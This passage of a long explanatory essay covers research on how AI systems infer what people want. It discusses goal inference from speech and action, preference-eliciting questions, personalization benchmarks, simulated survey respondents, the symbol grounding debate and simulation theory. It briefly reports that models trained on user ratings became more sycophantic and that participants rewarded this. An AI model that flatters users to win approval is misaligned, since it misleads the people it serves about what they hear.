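An example with invented numbers shows why combining actions and words helps. A guest is equally likely to want cake, crisps or fruit. She walks towards the end of the room that has the cake and the crisps, which she would do 80% of the time if she wanted either and 10% of the time if she wanted fruit. She also asks for a fork, which she would do 50% of the time if she wanted cake or fruit and 5% of the time if she wanted crisps. Her walk alone raises the probability that she wants cake to 47%, and her request alone raises it to 48%, while the two together raise it to 82%.

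The helper then takes the action with the best expected outcome across all the goals that remain possible, so it can help before it is sure which goal the woman has. But it must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what she wants. If it has been standing still and counts this as part of her plan, it will infer that she wants something she can get without help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems. On average, CLIPS gave the player's true goal a probability of 0.74. A version that used only the player's words reached 0.55, and one that used only the player's actions reached 0.31. The average for 100 human participants was 0.67. In a simulated household, where the tasks included setting the table, CLIPS reached 0.63, compared with 0.37 using words alone and 0.25 using actions alone. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from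 2023, reached 0.29 on the puzzles, but that result is weak evidence about current models.

These substantial gains from a single sentence of speech depend on a short list of possible goals, which CLIPS checks one by one, and on the assumption that the person is honestly summarizing part of her plan. A request to "make it nice for Grandma" doesn't name a step in a plan, and it might describe more goals than anyone could list.

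### Asking questions

A system can ask people what they want instead of waiting for them to mention it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the article task some labelled examples instead. The study had 388 participants in all.

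The study measured how much the probability GPT-4 gave to a person's actual answer changed after it learned something about them. Asking people questions worked better than having them write paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions worked better in all three tasks, though the study was too small to be sure of the result for the bread task. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and usually less so.

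The transcripts suggest why. Asked about stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice, one participant said he would probably have no problem with it if he was feeding his family, but would object if he was getting back at the corporation. A checkbox would have recorded his answer but not his reason, which also applies to cases nobody asked him about.

Another participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu. Li and colleagues infer that people may not fully understand their own preferences. Perhaps he wanted the website to accept any genuine address and had forgotten about universities, so the example helped him express a preference he already had. But he may have had no view about .edu until he saw it, in which case the question partly created the preference it was meant to discover. When the researchers compared people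 whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had written paragraphs, they found no sign that the questions had shifted anyone's judgements. This is reassuring, but the conversations lasted only five minutes, so it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that talks to someone every day.

*PRISM-X* gives a different reason to ask people for their preferences. Its survey respondents were more favourable towards systems that ask openly than towards systems that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles.

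Results from simulated users need more caution. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models can generally uncover a user's hidden preferences through conversation, though success varied widely between tasks. However, GPT-4o played the users, and a simulated user with a preference written into its instructions is easier to question than a person who hasn't yet thought about what they prefer.

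Some needs are also too small to be worth asking about, so a good waiter brings a second spoon unprompted. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 198 dialogues in which a user implied needs without stating them. The models had to infer a need from one remark or from several together, or offer something useful once the task was finished. The last was difficult for them, and their scores on six standard benchmarks only weakly predicted how well they did it, so it may not improve automatically as models get better at other things.

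### Written principles

Developers can also use language to tell a model what to aim for. LaCroix also argues that AI objectives need to become flexible, and that this takes language. Early AI programs followed explicit rules and broke down in situations the rules didn't cover. Modern systems learn flexible behaviour, but their objectives are still rigid because somebody has fixed them in advance as a formula.

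Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally favours good judgement over fixed rules and gives reasons for its instructions. It tells Claude to consider what a person wants from the conversation, their deeper goal, their unstated standards, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. To keep concern for wellbeing from becoming paternalism, it tells Claude to draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life, for example that flattery and encouraging isolation are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful.

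This only works for a model that has already learned from other text what flattery is and why people resent it. The model can use a few pages of principles to select from that knowledge, but they could not replace it. In the case of the colleague's diet, the principles provide a standard that her ratings lacked, since an assistant that mentions pastries every afternoon until she stops caring is manipulating her. They help less when she orders a cake despite her resolution, because her right to decide may then conflict with her wellbeing, and the model still has to judge which matters more. A company also chose these principles, and she might have chosen different ones.

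Users can also describe their own preferences. Kirk and colleagues invited people from the PRISM project back after two years, and 530 of them, in 52 countries, talked to four unlabelled models. One was an ordinary version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. Another had a written description of the user in its prompt. The researchers had trained a third on everyone's earlier ratings, and a fourth on the same ratings with a method that also learned something specific to each user.

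People preferred both models trained on ratings to the one with the written description. Descriptions that gave only facts such as age and employment worked about as well as those that also summarised the person's expressed preferences. The model adapted to the individual was barely better than the one trained on pooled ratings, so most of the improvement seems to have come from learning what people in general like in a short chat.

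These results don't establish that ratings reveal more about people than words do. The trained models were also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and the participants rewarded this. The written description may have done worse partly because it didn't make the model flatter anyone. Both kinds of information were also two years old, and a small model may not use a description well.

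### Predicting choices in experiments

If text teaches models what people want, it should help them predict what people do. Binz and colleagues tested this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a larger version of Llama 3.1 on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialised models psychologists had built for those tasks. It could also still predict choices after some changes to the tasks' stories and structure.

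Researchers disagree about what this success means for Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to calling Centaur a model of cognition because it specifies no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The same method could in principle fit any behavioural data, including data from other species. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching human outputs cannot show that a system thinks like a human, since it may produce those outputs in a very different way. To conclude that it does think like a human, its developers would need to defend the assumption that matching behaviour is enough.

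These objections hardly matter for forecasting, but they matter a good deal for inferring wants. Even a perfect Centaur would give only a person's policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already had that and still could not infer what the person wanted. If people in a gambling experiment regularly make a choice that loses them money, Centaur should predict the choice, but its predictions do not show whether they misunderstood the odds or enjoyed the risk.

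### Predicting one person's answers

Laboratory choices also reveal little about any particular person's life. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics from their childhoods to their views on current issues. The participants also answered surveys. The researchers gave each person's material to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own on 150 other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The paper's revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

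| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| random guessing | 35% |
| the commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| the same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from their age, sex, race and politics was hardly more accurate than guessing the most popular answer for everyone. Using their own accounts of their lives helped a lot. With both the interview and the surveys, the simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most popular answer and the rate at which people agreed with their own answers.

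Park and colleagues had removed questions that overlapped closely with the material the model received, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being in school probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers cut each interview to a bare summary of its content, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from what people said about themselves rather than how they said it.

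The participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by an average of 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28. People's tendencies were stable enough to allow better predictions, since their own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21. The simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to those that earn the most money.

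Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture how people see themselves without capturing how their values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. In other words, people may describe what they want better than how they act on it. This would seriously limit what anyone can learn from text, although five games with strangers are a narrow test of it. Even the successful predictions are only indirect evidence about preferences, because a person's answer about whether she trusts her neighbours, for example, doesn't state what she wants.

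Accuracy for a group can also hide mistakes about individuals. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o play each participant and repeat the experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did. But they matched each participant's individual judgements far less closely than participants matched their own, and they brought up different topics.

### Inferring what a user has not said

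An assistant usually has to infer a user's preferences from past conversations, mostly about other things, rather than from a two-hour interview. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) describes some of the ways preferences come up in these conversations. A user may mention a preference in passing, imply it with a rhetorical question or a metaphor, or develop it through experiences she describes over several conversations.

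*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested OpenAI models on such hints. Versions of GPT-5 chose or wrote a suitable response only 40% to 55% of the time. Across all the models tested, accuracy fell when a user's preferences had changed or went against the stereotype for people like her. The models were relying on what is common in the population, as one would expect after training on text about millions of people. That is a sensible starting point with a stranger, but a fault once the user has given evidence that she is different.

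*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at preferences that change. For example, a user who likes to discuss philosophy by Socratic questioning might become a chief executive and start to prefer direct advice, but never say so. If she then asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant must decide whether to answer directly or with another question. The researchers generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users and asked models to pick, from five responses, the one that best suited the user's current preferences. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong responses suited the old preference.

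The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On another 200 questions, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Giving these two models only the relevant conversations didn't improve their scores, so the length of the history was not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon.

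The low scores exaggerate how badly these models would serve a typical user. The researchers kept only the questions that five models all got wrong without the history, about 9% of the candidates. This removes users whose preferences are easy to guess, and it explains how some models could score below chance. A language model also invented each new preference. As a partial check, human annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the life event, and a majority picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' task, because the models had to find the old preference themselves and match the new one to a response.

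*HorizonBench* interprets its results as a failure to update beliefs about the user, but that failure explains only a small part of the models' errors. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of only 2.7 points. They did nearly as badly with users who had not changed at all. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated response 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

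This tendency may even be reasonable. To make their simulated users realistic, the researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, once before the event and again at the next survey. Only 17.5% of the events changed several of these preferences by a large amount, so an assistant that assumed a new job had changed someone's tastes would usually be wrong. It could ask, and a one-sentence reply would settle the matter, but someone who has just started a new job may not want to be asked whether her preferences have changed.

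## Whether words about bodily experience can be understood without a body

The dieting colleague writes to the assistant that orders her food: "Starving. Keep me away from the vending machine." The assistant should soon order something filling that suits her diet. A language model can probably do this, although it has never been hungry. Some philosophers and psychologists would say that it still doesn't know what "starving" means, and so doesn't really know what she wants.

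Their argument has three premises:

1. Knowing what people want requires knowing what words like "hungry" and "painful" mean.
2. Knowing what these words mean requires contact, through the senses or the body, with what they describe.
3. A system trained only on text has no such contact.

The third premise is hard to dispute. Many current models also learn from images, but a photograph of a hungry person doesn't make a model hungry, so the difficulty remains for words about sensations inside the body. Most of the debate is about the second premise. Whether the first is true depends on how much of a word's meaning someone must know to work out what another person wants, even though the premise seems obvious.

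### Definitions made of other words

Stevan Harnad gave the best-known defence of the second premise in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He considered someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more words the learner didn't know. Someone who already spoke another language might eventually decipher the dictionary, but someone with no first language never could. Harnad concluded that at least some words must get their meaning from a person's ability to recognise the things they refer to. Other words can then be defined in terms of these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise a zebra when she sees one.

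In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do, but denies that it understands, because it has only verbal descriptions, and these depend on somebody's direct contact with the world. To be grounded in his sense, a machine would also need a robot's ability to perceive and handle the things it talks about. He treats the feeling of understanding as a separate problem, and says nobody knows why a grounded robot would need that feeling.

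A robot could learn to recognise hungry people by how long ago they ate, how they look at food and how short-tempered they are, perhaps even more reliably than their friends do. It would have sensory contact with hunger without ever having been hungry, so Harnad's requirement doesn't obviously call for a body that can get hungry.

Psychologists who study "grounded cognition" hold that a person represents an apple by partly re-activating the sight of red, the sweet taste and the crunch, as Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) explain in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*. Brain imaging partly supports this, since understanding the word "kick" activates areas similar to those active in kicking. Friedrich and colleagues argue that a language model has only a "red" that lies somewhere between the words "apple", "communist", "sunrise" and "wine". But they also report that the most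 widely accepted view today is a hybrid one, in which people represent concepts partly in formats that are not sensory. If so, experience is one ingredient of human concepts, and it is not yet known what a system loses without it.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. After a while it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

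The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can reply that it sounds like a great idea, because B used to say such things. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks she has, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. These intentions concern things outside language, so they argue that a system that receives only the expressions has nothing from which to learn the relation.

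The bear example is weak evidence for this conclusion. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current assistants give sensible advice, since people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only the chat of two islanders. Bender and Koller can answer that better advice is just better imitation, and that their claim was about what a system can learn in principle. That answer is consistent, but it means that no performance can count against their claim, and the octopus's failure with the bear can't count for it either. A, the islander facing the bear, needs someone who can work out that she wants it gone and what might achieve that. Training on more text evidently helps a system do this, whether or not the system learns meaning.

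### Meaning from relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reject the second premise. They think a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. This is easiest to believe of words like "mortgage", since nobody learns what a mortgage is by looking at one. But "hungry" has many such relations too. Hunger comes from not eating, makes people impatient, is something dieters try to resist, and goes away after a meal. A system whose internal states are related in the same way would have an important part of the meaning of "hungry".

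Whether a given model has such states depends on its internal workings and can't be settled from its training data. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, agrees that researchers can learn little from success or failure on tests until they know what produces it. She describes experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal record of Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the model's predictions about his achievements changed to match. This suggests that the model's concepts are connected in a way that affects its behaviour. Pavlick argues that models trained only on text can capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning, although she says that this is a minority opinion and that the debate is still open.

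One objection to explaining meaning by the roles words play is that a system could get the relations between words right without connecting any of them to the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière address this in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish several things called grounding and argue that the relevant one is reference, the link between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. On the theories they draw on, an internal state refers to hunger if it carries information about hunger and has the function of doing so. A heart has the function of pumping because pumping is why animals still have hearts. Similarly, a model's internal state could acquire a function if training preserved it because it tracked something real.

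The information can reach the model indirectly, through what hungry people wrote. Mollo and Millière suggest that training on human feedback can supply the function, because it rewards answers for being true of the world, not just likely. They conclude that neither a body nor images are necessary or sufficient for reference. This answer depends on a contested theory of how functions arise, and on what raters reward, which is sometimes flattery. Still, it describes a way for words to connect to the world without the system's own senses, which the second premise rules out.

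### What people born blind know about colour

Studying people who have never seen colour tests how far language can replace a sense. For *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) questioned 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the three experiments.

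In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 kinds of object and said whether two objects of the same kind would probably share a colour. The blind participants were less likely to agree on simple facts. Only half said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and were less confident about two books. So both seemed to understand that a strawberry's colour is determined by nature, that a stop sign's colour is essential to its function, and that a publisher can choose any colour for a book.

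The second experiment used objects that nobody could have heard of. Participants imagined discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island, where they came across an object such as a green gem used for power or a yellow device for spraying chemicals in the home. They then judged how likely the next object of that kind was to be the same colour. The two groups again answered similarly, so the blind participants were applying a general theory of why things have colours, rather than repeating facts they had heard.

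In the third, participants explained why objects have the colours they do. About half of each group said that things like stop signs have their colours by convention, and about a quarter said that the colours make the objects easier to see. Participants could give a good explanation even when they had the colour wrong. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a participant who said polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat and stay warm.

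Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups of people and GPT-4 gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

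The researchers compared the answers using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers put the objects in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.5 with both blind and sighted people's. The differences within pairs in GPT-4's answers matched the blind group's fairly well (0.6) but had no reliable relation to the sighted group's (0.23). So language seems to carry a lot of information about appearance, but people and the model may extract it in different ways.

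Other studies found clearer effects of blindness. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reviews work in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged that bears are larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

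A blind person who knows that her sister wants a red dress can understand why, and can buy one if the shop labels the colour. This is good evidence against the strong version of the second premise, at least for colour. It is weaker evidence about machines, because people born blind still have four other senses, get hungry and grew up talking with people who cared for them, and a text-only model has had none of these experiences.

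### Comparing models with people, sense by sense

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured how far models' ratings of words differ from people's across many kinds of experience. They used two existing collections of ratings by thousands of people and gave the same instructions to four models for about 4,400 words. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, had no direct connection to a particular sense. Six measured how much people experience a thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hands, legs, mouth, head or torso.

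People also disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how closely a model's ratings matched one person's with how closely two people's ratings matched each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no sign that a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did.

| Model | Trained on images? | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Action scales (of 5) |
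|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone recovers much of how people think about pleasantness or excitement, but captures sensation poorly and movement even more poorly. One reason they suggest is that people seldom describe their movements in words. If so, the problem is partly a lack of text, as well as the lack of a body.

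Training on images appeared to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with about 26% for Google's models. However, the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies disclose little about training, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

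The scale for sensations inside the body is the most relevant to hunger and pain. On this scale, GPT-4's ratings matched an individual person's almost as closely as another person's did, with a gap of 0.11 standard deviations. The gap was 1.84 for GPT-3.5, 3.46 for PaLM and 4.06 for Gemini. Learning from images can't easily explain GPT-4's better result, since Gemini had learned from images and did worst. Having a body can't explain it either, since none of the models had one. But matching one person about as well as another person does is a fairly low standard, because individuals vary. Knowing that people feel hunger inside the body is also far from knowing how hunger feels.

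Later work suggests that some of the gap comes from how models use rating scales. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, studied GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. They treated each word's ratings as a point in space and calculated the distance between every pair of words:

$$d(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2}$$

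where $x_{ik}$ is the rating of word $i$ on scale $k$. "Pasta" should be close to "noodles" and far from "roses". They then compared the model's distances with the distances from human ratings. The rank correlation was only 0.192 at first, but rose to 0.724 after further training on people's ratings of other English words. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.577.

The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the model's match with people on actions, from 0.105 to 0.345. This would be surprising if the model had known nothing about the bodily side of these words before training. Training on questions and answers about the same kind of material helped much less, which also suggests that the model was partly learning how to give a rating. Wu and colleagues prefer to say that training reorganised the model's representations. On either interpretation, people's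 reports about their experience provided much of what a body was supposed to provide, though Harnad could fairly point out that those people had bodies.

Single words are also an odd test, because people express their wants in sentences. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, so that a wooden table and a table of data got separate scores. GPT-4's ratings agreed reasonably well with people's. People agreed with each other less about actions than about the senses, with a typical person's ratings correlating with everyone else's at about 0.47 for actions and 0.64 for senses. So a model's rating for an action can be some way from the human average and still be no further from it than many people's ratings are.

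### Noticing a value that nobody mentions

A system could know what "hungry" means and still fail to notice that it applies. For example, it might not recognise that someone is hungry if she writes only that she has been in meetings since seven, with nothing but coffee. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, tested for a similar failure with moral values such as dignity.

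Khamassi and colleagues call alignment "weak" when a system behaves acceptably without understanding the value involved. For example, it could protect privacy by refusing to disclose anything on a list of personal data, but nobody can write such a list for dignity. "Strong" alignment requires a system to understand what the value is and to be able to reason about people's intentions and represent what actions cause. They think a system needs all three to recognise that a value is at risk in an unfamiliar situation.

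Researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and early 2024. All three gave good answers when the question mentioned dignity, for instance in a scenario where a policeman orders an Indian man off the pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. In four other scenarios, dignity or well-being was at stake but the question didn't say so. Of the 12 results on these, one was a clear success and two were mixed. The systems were much better at defining dignity than at spotting a threat to it.

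These few prompts were an early test of systems that companies have since replaced several times, so the scores can't be used to judge current models. The distinction is still useful, and it doesn't depend on having a body. Khamassi and colleagues use "understanding" to mean something a researcher could test, and they say the abilities they require could be unlike human ones. But they doubt that current techniques can teach a system about dignity from descriptions of examples. They note that people usually learn about it by discussing stories and cases with one another, which has more to do with belonging to a community than with having a body.

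### Interests that nobody can report

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that people also have bodily interests they can't describe. A body regulates its internal states, fights off tumours and, in pregnancy, controls the supply of food to a fetus, and the person is unaware of most of this. Miller argues that these processes embody goals, in roughly the sense that a thermostat has one, and that an AI system aligned only with what people say or choose would miss them.

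One of his examples is a robot that spars with a woman training for a jujitsu competition. She tells it to come at her as hard as it can, but it shouldn't. Training her safely requires knowing how much pressure her elbow can take, which she may not be able to say. In another example, a teenager with anorexia says that she shouldn't eat today, while her body shows signs of dangerous starvation.

These are good reasons for a system to know about bodies, but not for it to have one. The woman has had her elbow all her life and doesn't know its limits. Doctors learned about joints, livers and tumours by dissecting, measuring and running trials, because bodily sensation reveals almost nothing about them. Miller himself says that people had to cut up corpses to understand their own anatomy, and that alignment with bodies would require AI systems to model what biology and medicine discover. A system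 without a body could use that knowledge as well as a surgeon can, and perhaps better if it had readings from sensors.

Pain is a harder case because no instrument measures it directly, but here too medicine relies on observing and asking. Many obstetricians who have never given birth learn what labour is like, and which drugs help, from women who have. Their knowledge depends on someone having felt the pain, but that person needn't be the obstetrician.

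Some of what a body does is also probably not in its owner's interest, let alone something she prefers. Evolution shaped bodies to reproduce, but a woman who takes the contraceptive pill is not mistaken about what she wants. Miller accepts that a person's considered wishes should sometimes take priority, as when someone with a terminal illness refuses further treatment. The facts about her body then show what her options will do to her, but she still has to rank them. This is usually simple, since most people want to stay alive and uninjured.

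### What missing experience costs in predicting preferences

To predict what someone will prefer, a system needs to know how a sensation affects her ranking of the options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying at a party is worth 1 more to the colleague than going home, apart from the noise, which would make her headache worse by 3. Going home is then better by 2, and under noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ she leaves 88% of the time. An observer who estimates the effect of the noise at 2 will predict a 73% chance that she leaves, which is less accurate but still makes leaving the likelier choice. An observer who estimates it at 0.5 will predict a 38% chance and expect her to stay.

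To infer people's preferences about headaches, a system needs a rough idea of how bad they are compared with other things, but it doesn't need to know what one feels like. Text contains many such comparisons, because people write about headaches that made them leave parties, miss work or pay for treatment. For common sensations, this should usually be enough. Errors are more likely when the options are close, when the sensation is unusual, or when people rarely describe the relevant details, such as how a heavy tray feels after ten minutes. A system without a similar body can't carry the tray to find out, as a person could, so it has to ask or look for signs, such as how often the waiter puts it down.

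Having felt something can also mislead. A person who gets mild headaches may badly underestimate a migraine because he assumes he already knows what a headache is like. The second premise may well be true if it means that a system without a body can't know what hunger or pain is like. But then the first premise is false for prediction, because the assistant can work out that its starving user wants lunch soon, and probably something filling, without knowing what her hunger is like.

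## Whether reading other people requires simulating them

Unlike the colleague's assistant, a friend who reads her message can imagine having eaten nothing since breakfast, notice that even a boiled egg now sounds wonderful, and conclude that she would be glad of one. Philosophers call this simulation, which means understanding another person by running one's own mental or bodily processes as if in their place. If people can understand one another only by simulation, a system that can't get hungry may be unable to work out what a hungry person wants, however much it has read.

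### Two ways to predict a choice

Robert Gordon proposed in 1986 that people understand each other by simulation, and Alvin Goldman became the idea's best-known defender. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a dieting colleague will accept a slice of cake. On Goldman's account, he starts by pretending to have her wants and beliefs, such as a liking for cake, a resolution not to eat any and a suspicion that refusing would look rude. He then makes a decision based on these pretend states, as he would with real ones, but doesn't act on it. If he decides to take the slice, he predicts that she will. In Gordon's version, he imagines being her and decides what to do, without first examining his own mental states and then attributing them to her.

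The rival view, called theory theory, holds that people understand each other by using a theory. The observer knows, perhaps without being able to put it into words, that people tend to pursue what they want, that resolutions weaken in front of food, and that guests dislike seeming rude. He applies this knowledge to the colleague as a forecaster applies knowledge of weather to today's pressure readings.

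Both procedures start from information about the colleague's circumstances. A simulator runs his own planner on that information, and a theorist applies a description of how other people's planners work. In the party calculation, a simulator would estimate how often hungry guests leave half a slice by imagining himself hungry with half a slice in front of him. A theorist would rely on what he has learned about hungry guests. Inverse planning can use either estimate.

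By simulating other people, an observer can predict them without knowing any psychology. But Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols objected in 1992 that simulators should then be good at predicting people's quirks, because they share them. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and took the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, which few people would predict. Defenders of simulation reply that reading about a row of stockings differs from standing in front of one, so the observer's decision-making gets the wrong input. That is a fair reply, but observers often have only a description to go on, which limits how much simulation can help them.

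Goldman later defended a mixture of the two, in which people rely on simulation for much of their understanding of others. A more useful question is therefore what people can still infer about others when they cannot simulate them.

### What happens when the bodies differ

If people read each other by simulation, an observer should make mistakes where his body or way of planning differs from the other person's, and those mistakes should lean towards what he would feel or do himself. If he uses a theory, his accuracy should depend on what he has learned, so he could read someone with a very different body well, and could misread someone with the same kind of body if he had learned little about other people.

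These predictions are less clear-cut than they look, because there are several kinds of simulation. Motor simulation is covert imitation of the movements one sees. A woman born without arms can't covertly imitate a guitarist's fingering, but she can imagine wanting to impress an audience. Studies of people with missing limbs therefore test motor simulation but not the imaginative kind. Either theory can also explain an effect of experience. A person who has burned her hand may re-create the feeling when she sees someone else touch a stove, or she may just have learned that burns hurt a lot.

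### Sticky mittens

Three-month-old babies can't yet pick things up. In a 2005 experiment, Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham let some of them do so with Velcro-covered mittens that stuck to toys when the babies swiped at them. One group played with the mittens before watching an adult reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and the other group played with them afterwards. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. Babies who had already used the mittens looked longer when the adult reached for the other toy than when she reached to a new place for the same toy, which suggests they had taken the toy to be her goal. Babies who had not yet used the mittens showed no such difference.

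A few minutes of reaching apparently changed how these babies saw someone else's reach. This is some of the best evidence that acting helps with understanding action, because the researchers controlled which babies got the experience first. But the babies also learned from using the mittens that hands can move toys, so the result doesn't show that they were simulating.

Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke found in 2019 that babies of the same age could sometimes manage without such practice. When a person's touch changed an object's state, the babies looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach than at a direct one. When the person only picked the object up, they did not clearly look longer at either reach.

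### Mirror neurons

In the 1990s Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues in Parma found cells in the motor areas of macaque brains that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched someone else do so. These "mirror neurons" inspired the direct-matching hypothesis, according to which an observer's brain automatically translates a movement he sees into the commands he would use to make it, and he knows what the other person is doing because he knows what those commands do. Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) quote a strong version from 2001, in which people understand an action when seeing it causes their own motor system to "resonate".

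The cells' activity would fit equally well if the observer first worked out what someone was doing and his motor system then responded, as Pomiechowska and Csibra suggest. Some motor activity seems to come after recognition. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, cite findings that people born without upper limbs use brain regions for moving the mouth and legs when they watch hand actions. Someone who turns pages with her foot can hardly recognise page-turning by copying the hand movement, but once she has recognised it, her brain may prepare the foot movement she would use.

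The evidence from brain damage is mixed. Many patients with damage to the motor system have trouble recognising actions, but their injuries usually extend beyond it and cause other difficulties. One patient, J.R., gradually lost the ability to produce actions as motor regions on both sides of his brain wasted away. Over three years, he continued to recognise other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

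Gregory Hickok's book *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014) argued against the idea that mirror neurons are the basis of understanding actions. *Reflections on Gregory Hickok’s The myth of mirror neurons* agrees, but objects that he goes too far in effectively denying the motor system any significant role. Studies of people born without the relevant limbs help to determine what that role is.

### Recognising actions one has never performed

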